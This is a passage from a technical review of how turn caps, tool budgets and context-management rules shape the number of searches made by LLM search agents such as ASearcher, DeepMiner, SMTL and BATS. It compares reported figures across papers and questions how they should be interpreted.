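This equals the recorded mean under a single cap of *C*(*R* + 1) turns. For an agent with a natural mean of 50 turns, a cap of 50 gives an average of 31.8 turns without restarts and 43.4 with one restart. The average rises even though the agent is no more persistent and loses its earlier findings when it restarts. In practice, restarts may help on some questions and hurt on others, since they remove both misleading conclusions and useful evidence.

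LexiHorizon used similar resets during training, which affected what the agent learned. MiroThinker-1.7 uses them when running the agent. A paper that uses restarts should therefore report both the turns per attempt and the total turns per question.

### A summary in place of the old context

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, criticize other open agents for either capping the number of turns or relying on a context window large enough to hold the whole run. Their own agents, which range from 2 to 35 billion parameters, use a separate model to summarize the history when the context passes a threshold, then continue in a fresh window that contains the summary. In principle, this allows runs of any length.

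The summary sorts the agent's findings into three groups. Trusted entries are facts that the agent has checked against a source and can reuse. Untrusted entries are claims that other sources contradict. Uncertain entries have only partial support, and each comes with a page to visit or a query to rerun.

This affects the number of searches in two opposite ways. Trusted entries save the agent from looking up the same fact twice, which ASearcher risked doing once it could no longer see its early turns. Uncertain entries prompt further searches. GPT-5-mini writes the summaries, so if the agent searches for longer after one, part of that persistence comes from GPT-5-mini rather than from the agent's reinforcement learning.

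The demonstrations used before reinforcement learning may also have favoured longer searches. Xie and colleagues collected them from an existing search agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, and checked each answer against a list of requirements. If an attempt at a factual task missed any requirement, they gave the agent the detailed evaluation as a hint and let it try again. They kept the second attempt only if it met every requirement. A model trained to imitate these runs is given no examples of an agent stopping with a requirement unmet.

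Their training method splits each run wherever the program condensed the context. A run with three condensations becomes four training examples, while a short run remains a single one. Unless the program adjusts for this, a long run counts several times towards the update, whether it succeeds or fails. Long runs would then influence the model more than under the original GRPO, which gives every rollout the same total weight. Whether that leads to more searching depends on how often the long runs succeed.

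The rule for managing context also differs between benchmarks. On BrowseComp, where the 35-billion-parameter agent reached 64.6 percent, Xie and colleagues followed earlier work and used a strategy called "discard-all" instead of their summaries. A search count from BrowseComp would therefore reflect a different context rule from the one used in training, even with the same model and turn cap.

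## Experiments that retrain an agent under different limits

ASearcher did not include a matching agent trained under a low cap from the start. Zhao and colleagues made that comparison on a smaller scale. They trained Qwen3-8B on 9,000 multi-step questions under caps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns, using four training methods, and tested each of the 16 agents under all four caps. If two agents trained with the same method under different caps search differently on the same test, the difference must come from training.

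The methods differ in how they assign credit. Search-R1 uses only the outcome reward. GiGPO also compares individual steps that different rollouts took from similar situations. Tree-GRPO starts new branches partway through a rollout and compares how they end. IGPO rewards each search by how much it raises the model's probability of producing the correct answer.

### Averages under four training caps

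Zhao and colleagues write in their main text that under a cap of 32 turns, Search-R1 and IGPO average about 8 turns and the other two methods about 4. The earlier discussion of their results used those figures, but the averages in the paper's appendix are much lower. The table gives the appendix averages for agents tested under the same cap as in training, with accuracy in brackets.

| Training method | Cap of 4 | Cap of 8 | Cap of 16 | Cap of 32 |
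|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 1.72 (49.5%) | 4.00 (44.3%) | 2.51 (37.9%) | 5.40 (43.3%) |
| GiGPO | 1.62 (47.2%) | 1.42 (43.4%) | 1.55 (45.0%) | 1.41 (42.3%) |
| IGPO | 3.00 (49.1%) | 2.70 (45.2%) | 2.96 (42.2%) | 2.16 (44.9%) |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.07 (44.6%) | 2.01 (44.7%) | 1.69 (42.7%) | 2.54 (44.3%) |

These averages are comparable because every agent attempted the same 4,125 test questions four times. They count turns, though, and one turn can contain several queries. The higher figures in the main text might describe rollouts during training, when the model's output was more random and every question needed several steps, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

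Only the Search-R1 agent searched clearly more as the cap rose, though it searched less under a cap of 16 than under a cap of 8. The GiGPO and IGPO agents searched less under the highest cap than under the lowest. For three of the four methods, raising the cap eightfold led to little or no extra searching.

Each cell in the table represents a single agent, and settings unrelated to the cap can also change the count. Under a cap of 4, IGPO averaged 2.99 turns with 32 questions per batch and 1.47 with 64. Most differences in the table are no larger than this gap of 1.52 turns. The rise from 1.72 to 5.40 is larger, and changing the batch size moved the Search-R1 average only between 1.63 and 2.05.

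A token limit may have held down the counts under the higher caps. Zhao and colleagues list a maximum response length of 4,096 tokens, with no separate value for longer runs. If that limit covers the whole run, including search results, a 32-turn run could average only 128 tokens per turn, and long runs would hit the token limit well before the turn cap. If it applies to each turn separately, it would have little effect on the counts.

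### Habits that persist when the cap changes

The clearest evidence that agents learn to search different amounts under different turn caps comes from two Search-R1 agents, both tested with 32 turns available. The agent trained under a cap of 4 averaged 1.73 turns, almost exactly what it had averaged under its own cap, while the agent trained under a cap of 32 averaged 5.40. By the end of training, the cap of 4 was cutting off almost no runs, yet the agent trained under it searched about a third as much as the other.

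This supports the earlier conclusion that a cap can affect an agent's behavior even when the average is well below the cap. The evidence is more limited than the paper's main text suggests, because it comes from one training method and the agent trained under a cap of 16 does not fit the pattern.

IGPO shows a different effect of the cap, one that lasted after the cap was raised. Zhao and colleagues trained an agent under their lowest cap, which they describe as four tool-call turns, and it made three searches on almost every question. When they let it use 8, 16 or 32 turns, it still averaged 3.00. The answer probably counts as one of the four turns, as in the original Search-R1 set-up, because no agent tested under this cap averages more than 3.00 searches and several come very close. Three searches would then be the most the agent could make and still answer.

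Raising the cap at test time showed that the agent had learned a fixed routine of using up its allowance and then answering. The average alone could not have shown this, because on a training curve an average so close to the maximum would look as if the cap were cutting off a model that would otherwise have continued.

The Search-R1 agent trained under a cap of 8 also seems to have learned a routine, since it searched about four times whether a question was easy or hard. It averaged about 4.0 searches when tested with 8, 16 or 32 turns. With only 4 turns it averaged 2.96, so if three searches was the maximum, at least 96 percent of its runs used all three. An agent with a constant chance of stopping that averaged 4 searches without a cap would have averaged 2.3 under the same limit, so the constant-chance formula describes this agent poorly.

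That routine failed when the cap was too low. The agent's accuracy fell from 44.3 percent under a cap of 8 to 21.0 percent under a cap of 4, presumably because many runs ended on a search instead of an answer. The Search-R1 agent trained under a cap of 32 lost about as much accuracy. GiGPO agents, which rarely made more than two searches, were almost unaffected.

The largest accuracy gain from extra turns at test time was 0.5 points, slightly more than the 0.3 points mentioned earlier. This result, in the appendix, is for the Search-R1 agent trained under a cap of 8 turns and tested with 32. According to the turn counts, the agents hardly ever used the extra turns.

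Higher training caps also reduced accuracy. When the cap rose from 4 to 32, Search-R1 lost 6.2 points, GiGPO 4.9 and IGPO 4.2, while Tree-GRPO stayed level. Zhao and colleagues attribute the losses to unstable training on long runs. They also caution that questions of this kind can almost always be resolved within 8 searches, so any benefit from searching further would be hard to see. The ASearcher results suggest that a model trained on questions that need 20 searches might respond quite differently to a higher cap.

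### Different methods under the same cap

Under the cap of 4, the IGPO agent searched almost twice as often as the GiGPO agent. Zhao and colleagues trace this to the rewards. GiGPO gives more credit to steps close to the end of a run, which favours short runs. IGPO gives search *t* the reward

$$r_t = \log P(\text{answer} \mid h_t) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid h_{t-1})$$

where *P* is the model's probability of writing the correct answer and *h<sub>t</sub>* is everything in the run up to and including that search. A search that raises the probability from 5 to 20 percent earns log 4, or about 1.39. It earns this even if the model goes on to answer wrongly, so searching can be reinforced in a failed run, where an outcome reward would discourage it.

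The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't hold for every batch size, as it should. In the four runs with larger batches, IGPO averaged about 1.5 turns, much the same as GiGPO. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, IGPO averaged 1.00 turns and answered only 29.7 percent of questions correctly. GiGPO was more consistent, averaging between 1.58 and 1.67 turns in all five combinations of model and tool-call format that the researchers compared.

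The documents available in training changed how much the agents searched by a similar amount. The standard Wikipedia collection lacks evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. When Zhao and colleagues trained on it instead of their corrected collection, the IGPO average fell from 2.99 to 1.67, while the Search-R1 average rose from 1.72 to 2.23. During Search-R1 training, the model still answered about half of the questions without evidence correctly at least once, probably from memory, so some of its reward did not depend on searching.

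Agents that made more searches often wrote worse queries. To measure query quality, the researchers ran the agents on 2,000 new questions and, at each step, had the untrained model write its own query from the same history. GiGPO's queries found 49.6 percent of the supporting documents, compared with 40.0 percent for the untrained model's. IGPO's queries were no better than the untrained model's, and 40 percent of the documents they returned had already appeared in the run. Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents with weak queries compensate by searching more.

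### Charging for each search

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, changed both the cap and the reward for searching. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO in the Search-R1 set-up and had a second model score every search turn. The scoring rules give 0.1 for correct format and 0.3 for helpful results, then subtract a penalty that grows with the number of searches so far. A correctly formatted and helpful search number *k* therefore scores

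$$r_k = 0.4 - \lambda_s k$$

where λ<sub>s</sub> sets the size of the penalty. With the default value of 0.1, a helpful third search earns 0.1, a fourth earns nothing and a fifth loses 0.1. A correct final answer is worth 1, so a fourth search can still pay if it makes a correct answer sufficiently more likely.

Caps of 4, 5 and 6 turns gave nearly identical accuracy curves. Wei and colleagues conclude that their method adapts well to the turn limit, but an agent that ignored the extra turns could produce the same curves. The penalty leaves the agent little reason to search a fourth time, and questions in the training set, Natural Questions, rarely require it.

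The penalty had a larger effect. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent made fewer unnecessary searches early in training and settled at a steady number of turns. With no penalty, it used turns erratically and sometimes excessively, and with a penalty of 0.3, it was less accurate.

The scoring rules help explain both problems. At 0.3, only the first helpful search scores above zero. At zero, every correctly formatted search earns at least 0.1 and a helpful one earns 0.4, so the agent can earn reward by looking up something it has already found. Growth in searching under this reward would not be evidence that an outcome reward trains an agent to persist.

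Repeated searching can achieve little, as one of the paper's example runs shows. When asked to name the sea where pearls are found in India, the agent searches four times in almost the same words. It uses its last turn on the fourth search and never answers, and a higher cap would probably have led to a fifth search.

### A cap too low for learning

Kalyan and Andrews (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Multi-Turn Search Agents*, tried a low cap on a task that usually takes more than one or two searches. They trained Qwen3-14B to answer legal questions from five years of Singapore court judgments. In each turn, the agent could search once by keyword, search once by meaning, or read one section of a judgment.

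One agent trained without a turn limit, and over 300 steps the share of its runs that cited the correct document rose from about 40 to 85 percent. The program forced the other agent to answer after two turns, enough to search once and read one section. Its share stayed between 10 and 15 percent throughout.

Kalyan and Andrews attribute this to a lack of successes for GRPO to learn from, but that is probably only part of the reason. Each group contained six rollouts, so if every rollout had a 12.5 percent chance of success, 55 percent of groups would still contain at least one success. The number of useful groups would be lower if the successes were concentrated on a few easy questions, which may have been the case.

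The reward is another possible explanation. A correct answer scores between 1 and 2, a wrong one between −1 and 0, and "I don't know" between 0 and 1. If each score falls in the middle of its range, an agent that is right 12.5 percent of the time averages −0.25 by answering and 0.5 by saying "I don't know". Training under a tight cap could therefore teach the agent to give up, which would keep the share of correct citations low.

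Kalyan and Andrews had planned to test whether the restricted agent's behaviour carried over to longer runs, but it had learned too little for the test to be informative. It is therefore unknown how long the agent would have searched with more turns. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they also stated the turn limit in the prompt, so their agent might have adjusted if the prompt had given a different limit.

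The unrestricted agent is better evidence of learned searching. On the same benchmark with the same tools, the model averaged 3.7 turns before training and 6.2 afterwards, and its accuracy rose from 53 to 85 percent. Turns increased even though a correct answer earned more reward when the agent used fewer turns and searches. A small part of the increase could come from the heavy penalty for malformed tool calls, since a model that keeps its calls valid can continue longer.

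Kalyan and Andrews also forced the finished agents to answer after a set number of turns, from 1 to 10. The untrained model stopped improving after about 6 turns, while the trained one kept improving up to 10. With fewer than 5 turns, the trained agent did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that it outperformed in longer runs. Like the Search-R1 agents trained under higher caps, it had learned a way of searching that works poorly when it has too few turns.

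### Raising the cap as the agent learns

A generous cap can also cause problems. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained agents to complete tasks on websites by clicking, typing, scrolling, going back and using a search engine. Each action counts as a step, so step totals include much more than searching. The agent sees only its three most recent pages and a record of its past actions, so it is unlikely to fill its context window before reaching the step limit.

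The training method keeps the agent's successful runs and teaches the model to imitate them. A run that reaches the limit without finishing counts as a failure and is discarded, so training never directly penalizes it. The cap still affects what the model learns, because it determines which successes are available to imitate. If the agent can complete a task in either 6 steps or 15, a cap of 10 leaves only the shorter route in the training data.

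Shen and colleagues first trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on about 750 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. They capped training runs at 5, 10 or 20 steps and gave every agent 30 steps in testing. The agent trained with 5 steps learned quickly at first but later got worse, and it often stopped too early in testing. The agent trained with 20 steps made longer runs but learned slowly, partly because it had come to associate success with going back and trying random links.

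The next experiment trained agents on much larger sets of tasks and added WebVoyager, which uses real websites. It compared two fixed step caps with a cap that rose from 10 to 30 steps during training.

| Training cap | Steps per run during training (WebVoyager) | WebVoyager success | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| 10 | Kept falling | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| 30 | Rose sharply | 45.2% | 19.0% |
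| 10, rising to 30 | Fell, then rose | 64.8% | 26.1% |

With the same model, tasks and training method, run length rose under the 30-step cap and fell under the other fixed cap. The agent trained with the 30-step cap explored more, but its success rate on WebVoyager ended 10.6 points below that of the model before training. Shen and colleagues describe its behaviour as aimless. A paper that reported only the 30-step run could present its curve as an agent learning to explore.

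In the run with the rising cap, the number of steps started to grow once the cap rose. The agent went back and used the search engine more often, and its success rate improved. As with other rising caps, we can't tell from the curve alone whether the agent learned to take more steps or was simply allowed more. If the researchers allowed 30 steps in every test, as they did in the first WebArena experiment, the growth must reflect a change in the model. If the test limit rose with the training limit, some of the growth could come from the higher limit.

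The final success rates are easier to interpret, because the fixed 30-step agent and the agent with the rising cap could both eventually take 30 steps. On WebVoyager, the rising-cap agent finished almost 20 points higher. Starting with short runs apparently taught it to complete simple tasks before it had many steps to use. Some of its later steps were still wasteful. When an action failed, it sometimes returned to the search engine and started over instead of trying another route on the same site, and it could do this several times in one run.

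The speed of the increase may matter too, though the evidence is thin. In a smaller WebArena experiment, Shen and colleagues compared two rules for the cap at iteration *i*:

$$h_i = \min(10 + i,\ 30) \qquad\text{or}\qquad h_i = \min(10i,\ 30)$$

After ten iterations, the second rule gave a success rate of 32.25 percent, compared with 29.5 percent for the first, a gap of fewer than two of the 62 test tasks. By then the first rule had only reached a cap of 20, while the second had reached 30 at the third iteration, so the agents differed in their highest cap as well as in how quickly it rose.

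An intermediate cap also worked best in *ZipRL* (2026), which trains search agents to compress their context as they go. The agent performed better when trained with a cap of 20 turns than with 5 or 30. The best cap for Zhao and colleagues' short questions was usually 4, so one value may not suit every task. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, the *ZipRL* agent averaged 13.8 turns.

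### Training with context management

Retraining can also show the effect of loosening the context limit without changing the turn cap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a research agent, trained by reinforcement learning, that averages 23 steps per task. Without context management, an agent of this kind can overflow its context within 10 iterations, but a rule that keeps important information and discards unneeded documents can let a run continue for more than 50.

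Moonshot AI reports that in an early experiment, a model trained with context management used 30 percent more iterations and performed better. It doesn't give the two averages, the tasks or the share of runs that filled the context. The 30 percent increase can't be compared directly with the final average of 23 steps, which comes from a later agent.

The higher ceiling alone could account for the whole difference. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of stopping after each iteration and would average 7.3 iterations without a limit. The capped-count formula gives an average of about 5.6 iterations with a ceiling of 10 and 7.3 with a ceiling of 50, a rise of 30 percent with no change in the model. A learned change could produce the same rise, especially if runs that once exceeded the limit now ended in correct answers that training could reinforce.

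The reward worked against longer runs. In a correct run of *T* steps with outcome reward *r*, step *i* receives

$$r\,\gamma^{T-i}$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.95 (an invented value), the first step of a correct 10-step run would receive 63 percent of the reward, compared with 23 percent in a correct 30-step run. If the early experiment used this rule, the model made more iterations despite a reward that favoured short runs. That would be easy to explain if the extra iterations came from room alone. If they were learned, the longer searches must have improved the answers enough to outweigh the discount.

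Testing both models with context management switched on would distinguish these explanations, since only a learned difference would remain.

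## Experiments that give the same model more room without retraining

If the weights stay fixed and only the limits change, any extra searching must come from the added room. Tang and colleagues made this comparison in October 2025 while developing DeepMiner, a 32-billion-parameter search agent. They first looked at how BrowseComp runs ended for GPT-OSS-120B, a model they had not trained.

Most of the model's failed runs ended because the context was full, even with a 128,000-token window. The model often detected that it had not found the answer and tried to search again, but had no space left. Tool results were typically 5 to 10 times as long as the model's own text. With a 32,000-token window, runs usually hit the limit after 10 to 15 turns.

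### DeepMiner's sliding window

Tang and colleagues found that a tool result mostly affects the model's next action and has little influence much later in the run. Their rule therefore keeps everything the model has written and removes only old tool results. It has two settings, a window size *W* and a slide step *S*, which they set to 5 and 3.

The program leaves all results in place until *W* of them have accumulated. After result number *t*, it calculates

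$$b = \max(1,\ t - W + S)$$

and replaces every result before number *b* with a note: "Previous tool output skipped. Rerun tool if needed." After the fifth result, *b* is 3, so results 1 and 2 disappear and results 3, 4 and 5 stay. Two more turns bring the number of visible results back to five. After the seventh, *b* is 5, and results 3 and 4 disappear as well. (The paper's formulas for training imply that three results go at a time, but the effect on space is similar.) The model can still see all its earlier queries and reasoning, so it knows what it has searched for even when it can no longer see what it found. MiroThinker's rule of keeping five results works in much the same way.

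With this rule, runs approached 100 turns within 32,000 tokens. The evaluation stopped runs at 100 turns, so some might have continued under a higher cap.

Tang and colleagues then compared GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on BrowseComp under three ways of handling context.

| Context management | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| External summaries | 10.0% | 25.3% | 31.6% |
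| Sliding window | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The sliding window raised accuracy by 24 points at 32,000 tokens without any change to the model. Most of that gain seems to come from having more space, since quadrupling the context to 128,000 tokens without the sliding window raised accuracy by 21 points. If 32,000 tokens hold 10 to 15 turns, 128,000 hold roughly 40 to 60. The remaining 3 points would then come from continuing to 100 turns.

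Those 3 points are uncertain because the comparison used a subset of BrowseComp. The scores are consistent with a subset of 300 questions, which would make the gap nine questions. Tang and colleagues say the scores in the last row are identical because runs nearly reach the 100-turn limit even with the smallest context. But separate runs with random sampling would rarely give the same score three times, so all three scores may come from the same set of runs.

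External summaries should also free up space, but they raised accuracy by less than 2 points at every size. The comparison doesn't include turn counts, so it is unclear whether the summaries failed to extend the runs or lost details that the model needed.

### Larger tool budgets

Yen and colleagues varied the tool budget instead. They tested several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet, on BrowseComp with budgets of 10 to 150 calls. The models ran in their SLIM framework, which summarises the history every 50 turns. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with two of Google's Gemini models in a ReAct framework. The table gives the average number of calls per question.

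| Model | Budget of 10 | 25 or 30 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 36.7 | 47.3 | 75.9 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 8.9 | 21.6 | 27.1 | 28.1 | 30.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.9 | 13.8 | 14.0 | 14.2 | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | – | 22.8 | 28.9 | 29.9 | – |

The first two rows use a budget of 25 in the second column and count searches and page reads together. The Gemini rows use a budget of 30 and count only searches, because page reads had a separate budget. Leaving out page reads makes little difference, since the Gemini agents read fewer than 1.4 pages per question on average.

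o3's average number of calls almost quadrupled between budgets of 10 and 50, with no training. An agent with a constant chance of stopping after each call, and an average of 75 calls when uncapped, would average 9.4, 21.4 and 36.7 calls under the first three budgets, which almost exactly matches o3's results. If designers had raised the budget in these steps during training, the same increase could have been mistaken for an agent learning to search. Accuracy rose from 22.0 to 44.7 percent over the same range, so the larger budget was useful.

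It's less clear what o3 does with a budget above 100. The main results give an average of 75.9 calls at 150, but when Yen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the average was 50.8. The second figure would mean that o3's number of calls had almost levelled off by a budget of 100.

Claude-4-Sonnet levelled off much earlier, although it was indistinguishable from o3 at a budget of 25. The constant-chance formula predicts about 68 calls for Claude at a budget of 150, more than twice as many as Claude made.

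Liu, Wang and colleagues report how many runs reached each budget, which shows more directly when a larger budget matters. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, 9.2 percent of runs reached a budget of 30, 0.8 percent reached 50 and none reached 100. Its average number of searches barely changed because even the smallest of these budgets stopped few runs. Gemini-2.5-Flash searched more, and 43 percent of its runs reached a budget of 30. Raising its budget from 30 to 50 added six searches on average, but raising it from 50 to 100 added only one. A larger budget alone changes the number of calls only in runs that the smaller budget would have stopped.

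These figures can also be used to check the rough correction for cut-off runs, which divides the recorded mean by the share of runs that ended on their own. Applied to the results at a budget of 30, the correction predicts that Pro would average 15.2 searches and Flash 39.8 if no runs were cut off. At a budget of 100, Pro averaged 14.2 and Flash 29.9. The correction worked well for Pro, where the budget of 30 stopped a tenth of runs, but was about a third too high for Flash, where it stopped four tenths.

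More room led to many more calls only when the questions were hard enough, as in ASearcher's second stage. On a difficult set of HealthBench questions, o3 averaged between 1.4 and 1.8 calls whatever its budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, its average rose from 4.1 calls at a budget of 10 to 11.4 at a budget of 150.

The amount of text each search returns also matters. In ReAct, with a budget of 10, o3 averaged 2.8 searches per BrowseComp question when each search added the contents of ten web pages. With five pages per search, it averaged 4.1 searches, and accuracy rose from 7.0 to 9.7 percent. Yen and colleagues suggest that the five extra pages were often irrelevant and filled the context. But cutting each page from 10,000 characters to 3,000, which should have freed even more space, left the average at 2.8 searches. Perhaps the number of irrelevant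 pages affected when o3 stopped, regardless of how much space they took up.

More calls did not always improve accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B made 60.5 calls in SLIM with a budget of 100 and 70.5 with a budget of 150, but its accuracy was 20.0 percent both times. With the larger budget, o3 still failed on 44 percent of questions, and in about 70 percent of those failures the correct answer had appeared in a tool result. More searching can correct these failures only if it leads the model to notice the answer it has already found.

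### Agents that stop with budget left

With a budget of 100 searches, Gemini-2.5-Pro left about 86 unused on an average question. According to Liu, Wang and colleagues, it stopped because it treated its answer as sufficient or because it was stuck. The context wasn't full, and the program kept only the most recent tool result, so lack of space does not explain the early stopping.

One experiment tested whether the agent would search differently if it knew how much budget it had left. After every tool result, Budget Tracker shows the agent how many searches and page reads it has used and how many remain. With the full budget of 100, this raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6 to 14.6 percent. With a budget of only 10, it raised accuracy from 10.3 to 12.8 percent, while average searches rose from 7.9 to 8.5 and page reads from 0.6 to 1.1. The agent made only about one more call, so most of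 that improvement probably came from choosing better searches and pages.

The tracker states the remaining budget, but its prompt also recommends three to five queries at a time while at least 70 percent of the budget remains, and a single query once less than 30 percent is left. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing the budget from the effect of being told how to use it. Giving the agent the same numbers without the advice would help separate the two.

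A blunter method is to reject the agent's answers. Each time the agent proposes one, the program reminds it of the remaining budget and prompts it to explore other sources, until it has declined to use its tools five times in a row. Accuracy improved at first and then reached a ceiling, which was higher when the agent also had the Budget Tracker. The effect resembles that of the minimum turn count Gao and colleagues imposed on ASearcher, but here the model had no special training for search.

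The largest increase came from BATS, a framework in which the model plans its work and checks its own answers. After each check, it can continue, change direction or accept the answer. If budget remains after it accepts an answer, the program starts a new attempt, and another model later chooses among the answers. With the same Gemini-2.5-Pro model and the same budget of 100, the average number of searches rose from 14.2 to 87.3 and accuracy rose from 12.6 to 24.6 percent.

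Searching therefore increased sixfold without training or a larger budget. Much of the increase comes from the rule that starts new attempts until a budget runs out, so it's poor evidence that the model is persistent. When Liu, Wang and colleagues stopped BATS at the first answer that passed its check, accuracy was 18.7 percent. Further attempts added 5.9 points.

### Fewer turns with more calls in each

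Designers can also give an agent more room by letting it make several calls per turn. In *Search More, Think Less*, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called SMTL to divide a question into subtasks and work on several at once, revising its plan every five turns. They evaluated the same trained agent with limits of 100 and 300 turns and compared it with two agents that make one call at a time. The totals in the table come from multiplying the two averages.

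| Agent | Steps | Calls per step | Approximate calls | BrowseComp accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 75.2 | 1.0 | 75 | 43.4% |
| MiroThinker 1.0 | 206.0 | 1.0 | 206 | 41.2% |
| SMTL, limit of 100 | 60.4 | 3.5 | 211 | 44.6% |
| SMTL, limit of 300 | 150.7 | 3.7 | 558 | 48.6% |

With the lower limit, SMTL took fewer than a third as many steps as MiroThinker but made about the same number of calls. (Chen and colleagues give SMTL's accuracy as 43.6 percent elsewhere in the paper, so its lead over Tongyi DeepResearch is uncertain.)

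Making several calls per step also fills the context sooner. When SMTL reaches 128,000 tokens without a confirmed answer, the program has it write a new plan from its history, then drops everything before that plan and lets it continue. Without this reset, many runs would probably have ended long before the 300th step.

Raising the step limit from 100 to 300 without retraining increased the average run by 90 steps. Chen and colleagues varied the limit from 50 to 300 and found that the median length of successful runs hardly changed, while the median failed run reached the limit at every setting. Failed runs therefore account for most of the increase in the average. If 45 percent of questions used all 200 extra steps, that alone would raise the average by 90, and about 51 percent of questions still failed at the higher limit.

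Accuracy rose by 4 or 5 points with the added steps, even though the median stayed flat. This means roughly a tenth of the successes at the higher limit were new. Even if all of these took more than 100 steps, they would be too few to move the median much.

SMTL's training may also help explain why it keeps going on questions it can't answer. During reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues allowed up to 120 turns and filtered out some failed runs that were too long or had reached the turn limit, so those runs affected neither the average reward nor the update. If this filter covered most runs that hit the limit, the agent rarely received a penalty for running out of turns. It continued well past 120 turns when the evaluation allowed it, while Zhao and colleagues' agents made little use of turns beyond their training cap.

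The agent had already learned to make parallel calls from demonstrations before reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues kept only demonstrations that averaged at least three calls per step, and when several attempts at a question succeeded, they kept only the shortest. These two rules favour many calls in few steps, which is how the finished agent searches.

Returning more results from each search partly substituted for more steps. Increasing the results per query from four to eight raised accuracy from 36.6 to over 41.8 percent with the 100-step limit, and from 43.8 to 47.0 percent with the 300-step limit. Yen and colleagues found the opposite when they reduced the number of results in ReAct. One likely reason is that their version of ReAct puts the full text of every result into the context, while SMTL searches and opens pages with separate tools.

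### What the models had learned beforehand

An experiment with fixed weights can show that a limit held back a model's searching, but not why the model would have continued. Tang and colleagues did not train GPT-OSS-120B themselves, but OpenAI's training before release may have rewarded long searches. The different call counts of o3, Claude and Gemini under the same budget could likewise reflect earlier training in searching, or differences in general ability and confidence.

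DeepMiner had examples of extended searching to copy before reinforcement learning began. Tang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-32B to imitate about 3,000 successful runs by stronger models. They generated those runs with the sliding window so that the context limit would not restrict the number of turns, then removed any that were excessively long.

After this stage, the model answered 21.2 percent of BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 15.6 percent for the best earlier open-source agent in Tang and colleagues' comparison. When they followed the same procedure but used HotpotQA questions for the demonstrations, the resulting model also scored 15.6 percent. Their own questions required information from at least four web sources and replaced specific details with vaguer descriptions, so the demonstrations based on them probably involved more searching.

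Reinforcement learning then used about 4,000 questions, with eight attempts at each and a reward based only on the final answer. Each attempt was capped at 60 turns and 40,000 tokens. The program split each attempt into training examples that matched what the model could see at each point, and counted each of the model's messages only once. Attempts grew steadily longer, the average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.60, and accuracy on BrowseComp rose from about 22 to 33.5 percent.

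The limits didn't rise during this stage, so the growth in length is evidence of learning. But Tang and colleagues measured length in tokens, not searches. Because the sliding window keeps the space for tool results roughly constant, most of the growth must be in the model's own text. A 40-turn run could grow by 10,000 tokens because the model searched more, adding 20 turns of 500 tokens each, or because it searched the same amount but wrote 250 more tokens of reasoning in each turn.

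Tang and colleagues also tested the finished agent with different tool budgets. Its accuracy rose steadily with the budget, passing 30 percent at about 60 calls and reaching 33.5 percent at 100. If runs that exhausted their budget counted as failures, roughly a tenth of the correct answers needed more than 60 calls. The agent could therefore benefit from more turns than it had in reinforcement learning. It may have learned this from the demonstrations, or it may have learned in shorter runs to continue until it found the answer.

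To help settle this, researchers could count the calls made by the version trained only to imitate demonstrations and by the finished version, both under the same cap of 100 turns. If the first version already used most of its turns, the 12-point gain in accuracy would have to come mainly from better queries or better use of the results.
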